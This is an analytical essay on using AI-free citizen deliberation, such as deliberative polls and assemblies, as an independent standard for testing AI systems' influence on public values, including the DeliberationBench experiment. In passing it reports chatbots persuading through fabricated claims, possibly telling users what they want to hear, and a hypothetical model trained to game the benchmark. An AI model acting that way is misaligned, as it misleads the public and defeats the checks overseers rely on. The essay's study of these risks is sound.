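# AI-free deliberation as a standard for public values

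## What is AI-free deliberation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI-free deliberation is structured discussion among citizens in which no AI system informs the participants, leads the discussion, translates, summarises or drafts. The participants, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence from people who disagree, discuss it in small groups and then give a judgement. Governments have used such meetings for decades, on electoral law, abortion, nuclear power and city budgets, but for most of that time AI was not available to use in them. The newer idea is to exclude AI deliberately and use the result as a fixed standard for checking what AI systems have learned about what people want, and what people have come to want since they began using AI.

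AI-free deliberation is meant to provide a fixed standard, because asking the public what an AI system should value can become circular. A company asks the public and trains its system accordingly. The system then talks with millions of people and, as experiments have found, shifts some of their opinions. When the company asks the public again, the answers partly reflect the system's influence.

### Why asking again does not help

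In a hypothetical case, a company surveys the adults of one country about whether an AI assistant that notices signs of failing memory in an elderly user should tell the family, or keep quiet unless the user agrees. Respondents favour telling the family by 52 per cent to 48, and the company trains the assistant to lean that way. Over the next year, the assistant discusses such cases with nearly everybody, politely but always with that lean. One in ten of the people who favoured privacy change their minds, and nobody moves in the other direction. A second survey gives 57 to 43, and another year at the same rate gives 61 to 39. The company can then report growing public support for its assistant's position, though the assistant's own influence produced that growth.

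Now imagine a second country where the assistant persuades no one, but a run of newspaper stories about swindled pensioners convinces the same one in ten each year. The surveys there also come out at 52, 57 and 61, so nobody could use those figures to tell the two countries apart. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around the 57 without showing what produced it. To tell the cases apart, the company needs something from outside the loop, such as people who never used the assistant or a way of forming opinions that doesn't involve it.

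The influence in the example is not necessarily bad, since the people who changed their minds may have heard a good argument. But the company cannot find out whether they did with the method it is using.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, give the clearest general statement of the problem, which is that AI learns from human behaviour it has already shaped. They distinguish this from model collapse, the decay of AI systems that train on AI-written text. Developers can fight model collapse by keeping old data, filtering out synthetic text or paying people to write something new. None of these measures solves the first problem, because AI has already shaped the behaviour of the people who write the new text, so even data produced entirely by humans can fail to be independent of AI.

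A formal model by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, shows how the echo can build up. One AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and reports an overall belief to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief. They therefore become overconfident, and their next reports pass that confidence back to the AI. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's report and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI, each trip round the loop multiplies the echoed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When that product is 1 or less, fresh observations eventually outweigh the echo and everyone arrives at the truth. When it is above 1, the echo outgrows the evidence and the probability of arriving at the truth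 is zero. With a hundred people and one AI, weights just over 0.1 on each side are enough to push the product above 1.

The theorem proves less about public values than it may seem to. It concerns a quantity with a right answer, which a question of values may not have, and the people in the model never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, so a large N does not by itself raise the product above the threshold. The double counting does carry over to public values, since developers who train on people's preferences commonly treat those preferences as if the AI had not influenced them. In messages from real users, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after releases of new GPT versions, though in some cases diversity rose over time. The drops are consistent with the loop,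 but they could also have occurred because a new release changed who used the system and for what.

A second model shows why a good alignment score gives no protection. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each simulated person a set of values and a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of them. At every step, the estimate moves towards the person's values, and those values move a little towards the estimate. The gap between the two is the natural measure of misalignment, but it can shrink through either movement. In the model, a small gap keeps people using the assistant even when their values and the assistant's estimate no longer fit changing circumstances, a state that Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine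 the same thing in a hospital, where radiologists who trained with an AI system confirm its suggestions and the system learns from the confirmations.

It is uncertain how far the circle has closed in practice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno themselves say that the evidence does not yet show how many people hand real decisions to AI rather than ask it for information. But the argument for an outside reference holds even if AI's influence is small, because nobody can measure that influence from inside the circle.

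### Mini-publics and how they work

The usual candidate for an outside reference is the mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Selection by lottery is called sortition. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to ancient Athens and notes that it has regained popularity since the 2010s. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes that public authorities ran in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected people. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* puts the number worldwide at over 1,000, including processes in schools, museums and pension funds.

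Three kinds matter most here. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, usually of 50 to 200 people, that meets over several days or weekends and agrees recommendations. A citizens' jury does much the same with fewer people and in less time. A deliberative poll gives its members the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate, so that the organisers can measure how opinions change. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD report with data up to 2020, gives these averages:

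| Kind | Members | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Under a week | Opinions before and after |

The first row is based on only six assemblies, in Canada and Ireland. The names of processes don't always match their type, and Česnulaitytė moved five processes named citizens' assemblies into the jury row because of how they worked.

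The deliberative poll is the kind that is easiest to follow from stage to stage and closest to a measuring instrument. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the sequence. The organisers draw a random sample of the population, give it a questionnaire and invite its members to a weekend meeting. Participants receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the issues in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and agree on questions to put to competing experts and politicians in a full session. At the end they fill in the original questionnaire again. Assemblies and juries often recruit differently, by sending 10,000 to 20,000 letters to random addresses and then drawing a group from those who accept, balanced by traits such as age and sex.

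In 2009 the Stanford team and its Polish partners used this procedure in Poznań to consider what to do with a football stadium after the 2012 European championship. The share of participants who wanted a private operator to run it commercially rose from 28 per cent before deliberation to 48 per cent afterwards. Support for having the city finance it fell from 27 per cent to 7 per cent.

Shortly before a Europe-wide poll, Fishkin and Luskin described giving participants three questionnaires, including one on arrival. The arrival questionnaire lets researchers distinguish what participants learned at home, whether from the briefing papers or other sources, from what happened during the event. Most people can now consult a chatbot at home, so the period before arrival deserves more attention than it used to get.

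Unlike a deliberative poll, an assembly ends with its members drafting recommendations together and voting on them, most often by majority. They often publish a minority report as well. Assembly members can usually ask for further experts along the way, whereas poll participants have no say over the poll's design. That fixed design makes the poll useful for measurement, because organisers can put the same questions to another group, or to an AI system, and compare the answers. But participants can only choose among options that somebody else wrote. Keeping AI out of an assembly that meets on weekends spread over eleven months is also much harder than keeping it out of a single weekend, because members go home between meetings.

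What "AI-free" would exclude depends on how strictly it is defined. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, lists nine kinds of AI tool for public participation. They include programs that draft information, sort and condense contributions, translate, transcribe, answer questions, moderate online comments and facilitate live discussion. A strict rule would bar them all, while a looser one might permit transcription, which adds no arguments of its own, but bar a chatbot that explains the briefing papers. Practice is moving towards more AI, but some practitioners want limits. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, warns against feeding transcripts to a language model and handing the summary back to the group as "what you said". It reports that practitioners call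 the effect a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. It would still accept a first-pass AI summary that a human facilitator has reviewed and the group then revises.

Stanford University presents the changes of opinion after a deliberation as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that this describes a hypothetical public, not the existing one. Considered judgement, the view a person holds after getting relevant information, hearing opposing reasons and having time to think, may differ a good deal from what the same person would say today. An AI system that follows considered judgement will therefore sometimes disappoint the existing public.

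### Source, test, authority

Discussions of public input to AI tend to conflate three possible uses for the result of a deliberation. It might be a source of the values an AI system follows. It might be a test of an AI system's effect on opinion, or of a cheaper measure of public values, such as a survey. Or it might have the authority to settle a question for everyone, including people who did not take part.

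Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model on written principles drawn from public input, comes closest so far to the source job. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own principles, and presents the approach as a route to more democratic alignment. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) make a specific proposal for the test job in *DeliberationBench*, where they compare the opinion changes that chatbots cause with those in earlier deliberative polls. Kyi and colleagues go furthest towards giving assemblies authority. They propose "consent assemblies" that would decide, on behalf of the wider population, whether and on what terms companies may use people's data, including for training generative AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should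 not decide* proposes that assemblies set in advance the limits within which officials may act in an emergency.

Authority of this kind has some precedent. In 2017 the South Korean government gave 471 citizens three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The citizens recommended resuming construction, and the government did so.

The standard objections to mini-publics have different force depending on whether the deliberation serves as a source of values, a test or an authority. Prior AI exposure, meaning AI's influence on participants before they met, does most damage to a test, because the test is worth running only if it is independent of AI. It matters less for an authority. An election is still valid when voters have read newspapers, and a citizen's judgement is still her own when a chatbot has contributed to it. Cost and coverage matter most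 for a source, which needs to be broad because an AI system meets an endless variety of value questions. A test can use a sample of those questions, and an authority may only need to settle a few. The objection that most people took no part is close to decisive against a binding verdict, unless someone with a mandate, such as a parliament, has agreed to honour it. It has little force against a test, which binds nobody. Control of the agenda is a problem for all three, because a slanted briefing gives a source the wrong values, makes a test inaccurate, and means the organisers have partly made an authority's decision in advance.

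The jobs also interfere with each other. If a developer trains a system on the result of a deliberation, the system's later agreement with that result shows only that the training worked. Hewitt and colleagues therefore say that developers should not use their benchmark as a training target. Anyone who wanted to use deliberations as both a source and a test would have to keep some of them out of training.

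### The proposal at its strongest

With those repairs, AI-free deliberation starts with a body that has no stake in any AI company. It draws up a limited list of value questions on which AI systems cannot avoid taking some stance. It then commissions mini-publics on them, in which humans write the briefings, answer the questions, lead the groups and record the outcome. Members state their views before and after deliberating, and the organisers publish both sets of views and the briefing materials. Some results go to developers as guidance, while others stay sealed until the systems are ready for testing. Surveys and AI-run consultations continue for the thousands of questions that no mini-public will reach. Where both kinds of answer exist and they differ, someone has to explain why. The results are binding only if elected bodies choose to make them so.

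None of the writers above proposes all of this. Fishkin contributed the idea that considered judgement can be measured, long before chatbots existed. Hewitt and colleagues contributed the test but do not require that AI be absent. Anthropic's project collected values from the public without a rule against AI influence, Kyi and colleagues are concerned with consent to data use, and DemocracyNext wants to keep AI out of particular moments rather than the whole process. The combination is a reconstruction and should not be credited or blamed as if it were a worked-out programme.

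Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the usual remedies for this circularity all assume an AI-free human baseline that someone can still preserve or sample, and they doubt that it exists. A defender can answer that a mini-public also makes people give reasons to others who disagree, so they have to defend or drop any opinion they absorbed from a chatbot without much thought. This answer works as long as somebody in the room disagrees. If everyone has picked up the same assumption from the same few AI systems, there may be no one to challenge it, and it will go unexamined.

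## How would deliberation be used to test an AI system's influence?

An AI system that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor source of information, so a test of its influence has to separate good influence from bad. DeliberationBench, a benchmark built by Hewitt and colleagues, does this by using the results of past deliberative polls. The idea, which Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, is that talking with an AI system about a policy should change a person's views in roughly the way that a deliberative poll on the same policy would have. If the two change people's views in opposite directions, the AI system's influence needs an explanation.

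People who disagree about taxes will also disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes, but they may still agree that balanced briefings, rival experts and arguments with strangers are a fair way to change someone's mind. Hewitt and colleagues also think that deliberative polls largely avoid the usual worries about AI persuasion: that it will favour one political side, have little to do with the truth or bypass people's own judgement. These arguments depend on the assumption, which Kroner Dale and colleagues state openly, that opinions in a deliberative poll change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion.

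### The experiment

The reference data come from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 US participants in all.

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Subjects | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 962 | Fossil fuels and alternative energy | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 582 | Voting systems and rules for casting a vote | 8 |
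| Meta Community Forum | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

The 65 proposals fall under 12 topics. One would tax the wealth of the richest Americans annually, and another would make chatbots "predictable and inoffensive by default". Respondents rate nearly all of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). More than half concern chatbots, because Hewitt and colleagues prioritized recent polls over politically important subjects. They left out some issues, including immigration, because the facts had changed since the last poll.

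For the AI side, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service that finds paid research participants. Each person rated the proposals in one randomly chosen topic, had a text conversation with an AI model, and then rated the proposals again. The researchers chose the model at random from six: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1.

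Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with a chatbot. In an opening message they could edit, participants asked the chatbot to act as a discussion partner while they explored their own views. The researchers told the models to conceal their names but otherwise left them in their default state, because they wanted to measure ordinary influence rather than a deliberate attempt to persuade. Conversations averaged ten minutes and 6.6 participant messages.

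The remaining quarter chatted with the same models about travel instead of the proposals, and answered the same questions. This control group matters because people often change their answers a little when they are asked the same questions twice, whatever happened in between. Half the topics are also about chatbots, so ten minutes with any chatbot might change someone's opinion of how chatbots should behave.

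### From conversations to a score

For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers subtract the average rating before the AI conversations from the average rating after them. They do the same for the deliberative poll, then check whether the proposals that gained most in the poll also tended to gain most in the conversations.

Invented figures for a poll on city transport show how this works:

| Proposal | Shift after deliberation | Shift after AI conversations |
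|---|---|---|
| Build a tram line | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Make buses free | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Charge cars to enter the centre | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Build more car parks | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. The AI conversations moved people less than the deliberation did, and in the opposite direction on the charge for cars, but the ranking is the same in both columns.

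A correlation compares the pattern of shifts across proposals but ignores their overall level. If the AI system had raised support for every proposal by another half a point, the correlation would still be 0.95, but the system would have increased support for the charge and the car parks, which both lost support in the deliberation. Anyone who relies on the score also needs to see the individual shifts.

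### What the conversations did to opinion

In the groups that discussed policy, 44 per cent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. Part of that movement is normal variation in survey answers.

The average shifts were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls, both for US policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that if the two sets of shifts were unrelated, chance would produce an association at least this strong about once in fifty tries. It does not measure how closely the shifts match. The association also held within groups of participants who shared a party or a starting attitude, so it does not come from one political camp alone.

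The travel group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 for US policy and 0.26 for chatbots). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the matching shifts. That is the most likely explanation, but the travel group had only about a thousand members, a third as many as the topic group, so its averages are roughly 1.7 times as noisy and a real association would have been harder to detect. Directly testing the difference between the two groups would give stronger evidence than finding a significant result in only one of them.

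The 65 proposals also provide fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence. The climate poll supplies 12 of the 29 US policy proposals, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that nearly all the changes of opinion in that poll favoured doing more about climate change. A chatbot with a general lean towards climate action would match the poll on most of those 12, even if its arguments were bad.

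Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any difference in how the six models affected participants' opinions. The models' effects differed significantly only on US emissions targets, and that result did not survive a correction for running twelve such tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most of the qualities they judged, and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. How much people like a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it affects their opinions.

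Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity between models encouraging, but it is less so if the models share a fault. Friends who use different chatbots might notice a slant by comparing what they have heard, but not if every chatbot has the same slant.

Polarisation fell in the polls but not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinion by its standard deviation, which is larger when answers lie further from the average. The spread fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, though their data do not confirm, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less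 likely to do.

These figures do not show that chatbots polarise people, because the rise in spread was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Part of the fall in spread in the polls may also have come from asking people twice. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, compared the Meta forum's participants in all four countries with a control group that only filled in the two questionnaires. On the median question, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3 per cent among those who deliberated and by 5.8 per cent among those who did not. In an earlier Meta forum, the control group converged slightly more than the deliberators did. Subtracting each control group's change would make the comparison between AI conversations and deliberation fairer.

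### The right direction for the wrong reasons

Suppose two chatbots each raise support for offshore wind by half a point, as much as a deliberative poll did. One explains the costs and benefits and answers questions about both. The other gives a string of impressive figures, some of them false, and never mentions the costs. They get the same score on DeliberationBench because it records only the views people ended up with.

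*AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports on two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them with factual claims, some of them fabricated. Deliberation may work differently. Goyal and colleagues analysed 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups of American students. Groups moved further towards a proposal when their members spoke in its favour, and the link was stronger when speakers backed their positions with examples or anecdotes. Whether a statement contained anything new made no detectable difference. The study shows associations rather than causes, and a language model did the scoring, so it is only a hint that people in a group respond to something other than the amount of information.

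An average also doesn't show whose opinions changed. A proposal's average rating can rise by half a point because everyone warmed to it slightly, or because some opponents became supporters while a smaller number of supporters turned against it. Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how much people's ratings change order. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards. τ is 1 if every pair keeps its order, and 0 if as many pairs swap as stay. In the 2023 Meta forum, the median τ was 0.33 among people who deliberated and 0.39 among those who only answered the survey twice, so deliberation reordered opinions more than repeating the survey did. Hewitt and colleagues could add the same measure to their AI data. Reproducing both the average shift and the reordering would be a harder test for a chatbot, but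 it still wouldn't test the chatbot's arguments.

A match on DeliberationBench is therefore weak evidence of good influence, while a mismatch is more useful because it gives a reason to look further. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat the benchmark in much this way. They would be concerned by a correlation of zero, and more concerned by a negative correlation, but they don't regard a correlation of 1 as ideal. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come away with true beliefs and whether a model presents different viewpoints fairly.

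Training a model to raise its score would destroy even this limited value. Participants in the climate poll became keener on renewable energy. A developer could match that shift more closely by training the model to praise solar and wind power to everyone and leave out the difficulties, because the score measures only the shift, not how the model produced it. The model would then score higher while doing worse by the standard behind the benchmark, which was that people should change their minds after hearing both sides.

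### What a reference standard needs

In medical research, incorporation bias occurs when the method being tested forms part of the reference it is compared with. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The researchers compared the scans with doctors' decisions to operate, but the doctors had used the scans in deciding, so the scans looked more accurate than they were. A deliberative poll used to test chatbots would have the same defect if its participants had formed their opinions with chatbots.

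A reference standard can be independent of the system being tested and still be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* explains this for AI programs that look for infections at the roots of teeth. A dentist who studies a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent check on a program that reads the X-ray, but the scan still misses about one in ten of the infections found in tissue samples. A reference can also be accurate about the wrong thing. If an expert marks dark patches on X-rays, a program that agrees with the expert can find dark patches, which are not always infections.

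Nobody can check a deliberative poll against the public's real considered judgement the way a doctor can check a diagnosis against a tissue sample. The case for the poll's accuracy therefore has to rest on the quality of its briefings, sample and discussions. Even a perfect measurement of how deliberation shifts opinion would measure good influence only if deliberation is itself a good influence.

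The four polls behind DeliberationBench were not strictly AI-free. The climate poll and the Meta forum both took place on a Stanford video platform with an automated moderator, so at least 48 of the 65 proposals come from polls that used one. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the moderator runs a queue in which each speaker gets 45 seconds, nudges people who have stayed silent, intervenes against uncivil language and moves the group through its agenda. It leaves some decisions to the members by polling them, for example on whether they have discussed a proposal enough.

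The climate poll's use of an AI moderator matters less for a test of chatbots than it might seem, because the moderator could affect who spoke and for how long but did not argue with anyone about wind power. The poll also took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have discussed energy policy with a chatbot. It therefore breaks a strict rule against AI but is still independent of the systems it helps to test. A poll held today with human moderators and paper briefings would satisfy that rule but might not be independent, because its participants might have spent the previous year consulting chatbots about the subject. The model being tested may also have been trained on a poll's published results, which would make the comparison less independent.

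A reference must also be repeatable. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample would have changed its mind in broadly the same way. Organisers can check this by holding the same deliberation twice. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, on how far AI systems should give up accuracy to be explainable. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days, and both followed the same process so that the researchers could compare the results. Two juries of that size are a small check, but the design would work equally well for deliberative polls.

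The last requirement is up-to-date polling. Hewitt and colleagues expect many of their 65 questions to need new polls soon, especially the ones about AI. The chatbot opinions in the benchmark date from 2023 and the models date from 2025, so Hewitt and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot.

### How noise hides a match

Poor repeatability does measurable damage, because random error makes two things look less alike than they are. The average shift in a poll is partly a real effect of deliberation and partly an accident of who attended and how they happened to answer that day. The same goes for the AI conversations. If the accidents on the two sides are unrelated, they spread out both sets of figures without adding anything to what the sets have in common, and the correlation falls. A formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman gives the size of the fall:

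observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation between proposals that reflects real differences in their shifts. It runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for perfect measurement. Suppose the AI shifts have a reliability of 0.6, the poll shifts have a reliability of 0.7, and the true correlation between them is 0.62. The observed correlation would be the true correlation times the square root of the product of the reliabilities, or 0.62 × √(0.6 × 0.7), which is about 0.40. A reader who saw only the 0.40 would think the two sets of shifts match much less closely than they do. Hewitt and colleagues say their own estimates probably understate the association for this reason.

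The formula also shows why one model is harder to test than six pooled. Suppose individual rating changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true shifts vary between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.3. With all six models pooled, about 255 people discussed each topic, and the reliability of the AI shifts would be about 0.85. For one model, with 43 people per topic, it would be about 0.49. With a poll reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.62 would appear as 0.48 for the pooled models and 0.36 for the single one. To match the pooled precision for one new model, a developer would need about as many participants as the whole experiment had.

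Adding more conversations with the AI system does not reduce the noise in the poll. If the poll's reliability is 0.7, even an AI system with an identical true pattern of shifts would show a correlation of at most 0.84. Holding each poll twice and correlating the two sets of shifts would give an estimate of its reliability.

Running the formula backwards, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root, is a risky way to recover the true correlation. In a simulation reported in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, though no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also holds only when the errors on the two sides are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that other kinds of error can raise a correlation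 instead of lowering it. If the wording of a proposal makes people more favourable the second time they read it, that adds the same false shift to the poll and the AI conversations, making them look more alike. The travel group offers some protection against this error, since its members read the same wording twice and showed no clear match with the polls.

Because human experiments of this size are expensive, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to develop simulated users, AI programs that act as survey participants. Each new model would talk to the simulated users first, and a human experiment would follow only if the results looked abnormal. They intend to check the simulation against their human data. The plan would make frequent testing affordable, but it puts AI back into a test whose value depends on independence from AI. If a simulated user finds the same bad arguments convincing as the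 model under test, the results would look normal and no human experiment would follow. A language model may also play a different kind of person depending on the subject of the conversation, which would make the simulated treatment and control groups no longer comparable. Human experiments on a random sample of the models that passed the simulation would show how often it misses a problem.

### When the AI informs people better than the poll did

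Hewitt and colleagues list several limits of their work. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can do that neutrally. The idea that deliberation is a good influence comes from Western liberal democracy, and communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share it. All the data come from the United States.

They also accept that an AI system might influence people better than a deliberative poll did, which is the most awkward case for the benchmark. For example, the briefing for a poll on energy might include optimistic estimates of the future cost of hydrogen, and the participants might become more favourable to it. If the estimates turned out to be wrong three years later, a chatbot that explained this would make its users less favourable to hydrogen, and it would score worse on the benchmark because their views differed from the poll's results.

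Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should investigate each large difference individually and look at how the influence worked on both sides. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the benchmark's appeal, which was that people could agree on a fair process without agreeing on energy policy. To decide whether the chatbot or the poll informed people better about hydrogen, the investigators have to judge the evidence on hydrogen. They can often settle a dispute over a fact such as a price, but they may disagree about how much weight to give jobs against clean air, just as the public does.

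Some differences warrant suspicion whatever one thinks of the policy. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about influence that benefits the company behind the model. Several of the chatbot proposals could reveal such influence, including one to let chatbots personalise conversations using data such as people's online activity, and another to let them draw on past conversations without telling the user. If participants in a deliberative poll turned against those proposals while a company's chatbot made its users more favourable to them, the company would have to explain why.

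## Which public deliberations have guided AI so far?

Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI many times since 2023, but few of these consultations were deliberations. Most collected opinions from people one at a time, and several used AI to gather or interpret the answers. The closest recent case to an AI-free deliberation took place in 2026 in Snohomish County, Washington State. It advised the county government on its own use of AI, not on training a model.

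| Process | People | Lottery? | Discussion? | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | No, a survey sample | No, votes on statements | Software grouped the voters | An experimental model |
| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2023 | 403 online voters, then two workshops | No | In the workshops | Transcripts and summaries | Advice to the digital ministry |
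| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No | No, individual rankings | Wrote the options, compared the rankings, proposed changes | Some changes to OpenAI's rules |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude | No | No, individual interviews | Conducted the interviews | A picture of users' hopes |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 residents, of whom 29 finished | Yes | Yes, over three weekends | None reported in the meetings | 35 recommendations to the county council |

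Meta's Community Forums, which supplied part of DeliberationBench, did involve group discussion, though with an automated moderator.

### What developers asked the public

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The most widely supported statements became a model's "constitution", Anthropic's term for the written principles it uses in training.

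Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was in some areas less biased than one trained on the company's own constitution. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* goes further, claiming that the project's work with Anthropic and OpenAI showed democracy "can do a good job deciding how to govern AI". But the finished model's lower bias doesn't show that the voters would have kept the same principles after hearing objections to them, and on Polis nobody has to answer an objection.

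Little of the project reached the models that people use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, came mostly from inside the company. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Claude therefore helped write the main statement of its own values, which makes an outside check more useful.

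The 2023 votes may still be useful as a historical record. Participants cast them less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when most people had had little time to pick up opinions from a chatbot. Repeating the vote with the same statements and a similar sample now could show how far opinion has moved, but not whether AI caused the change.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore treats this as proof that consultation can scale, and it probably is, at least for learning what users want. But the survey doesn't work as an outside reference, because only users took part and an AI system asked the questions. Anthropic also plans to extend its conversations with outside groups from moral formation to AI's effects on work, institutions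 and power. It speaks of deepening existing relationships, which suggests it will consult invited partners rather than a sample of the public.

OpenAI has let public input change its rules more directly. In 2023 it paid ten teams to prototype ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions later pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a full attempt to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

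About 1,000 people each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-written answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

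OpenAI then tried two methods of finding changes to the Spec that would close the gaps. In the automated method, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the AI ranking closer to the human ones. In the other, a researcher read through the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's method showed that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

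So the public did influence a developer's rules, but AI was involved at almost every stage. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec. It also acknowledges that participants judged each difference in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot, and that nobody asked them whether the final wording matched what they had meant. In an assembly, members have to argue about such trade-offs and then vote on the wording themselves. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

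### Alignment assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project uses the name "alignment assembly" for a group of pilots from 2023 that includes Collective Constitutional AI. Another pilot surveyed the American public for OpenAI about which risks of language models worried them most. A third was about how Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, should respond when developers train AI on work under those licences. The name covers much more than citizens' assemblies. For example, the OpenAI pilot used a wiki survey, in which people vote on items and can add new ones.

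Taiwan's pilot combined voting with discussion. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* reports that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on Polis, about 21 each, and submitted 126 statements about generative AI. The organisers used the voting patterns to set themes for two workshops. Participants watched a skit introducing the issues, then split into six groups to work out possible policies on subjects such as intellectual property and education. AI tools transcribed the discussions and summarised the conclusions.

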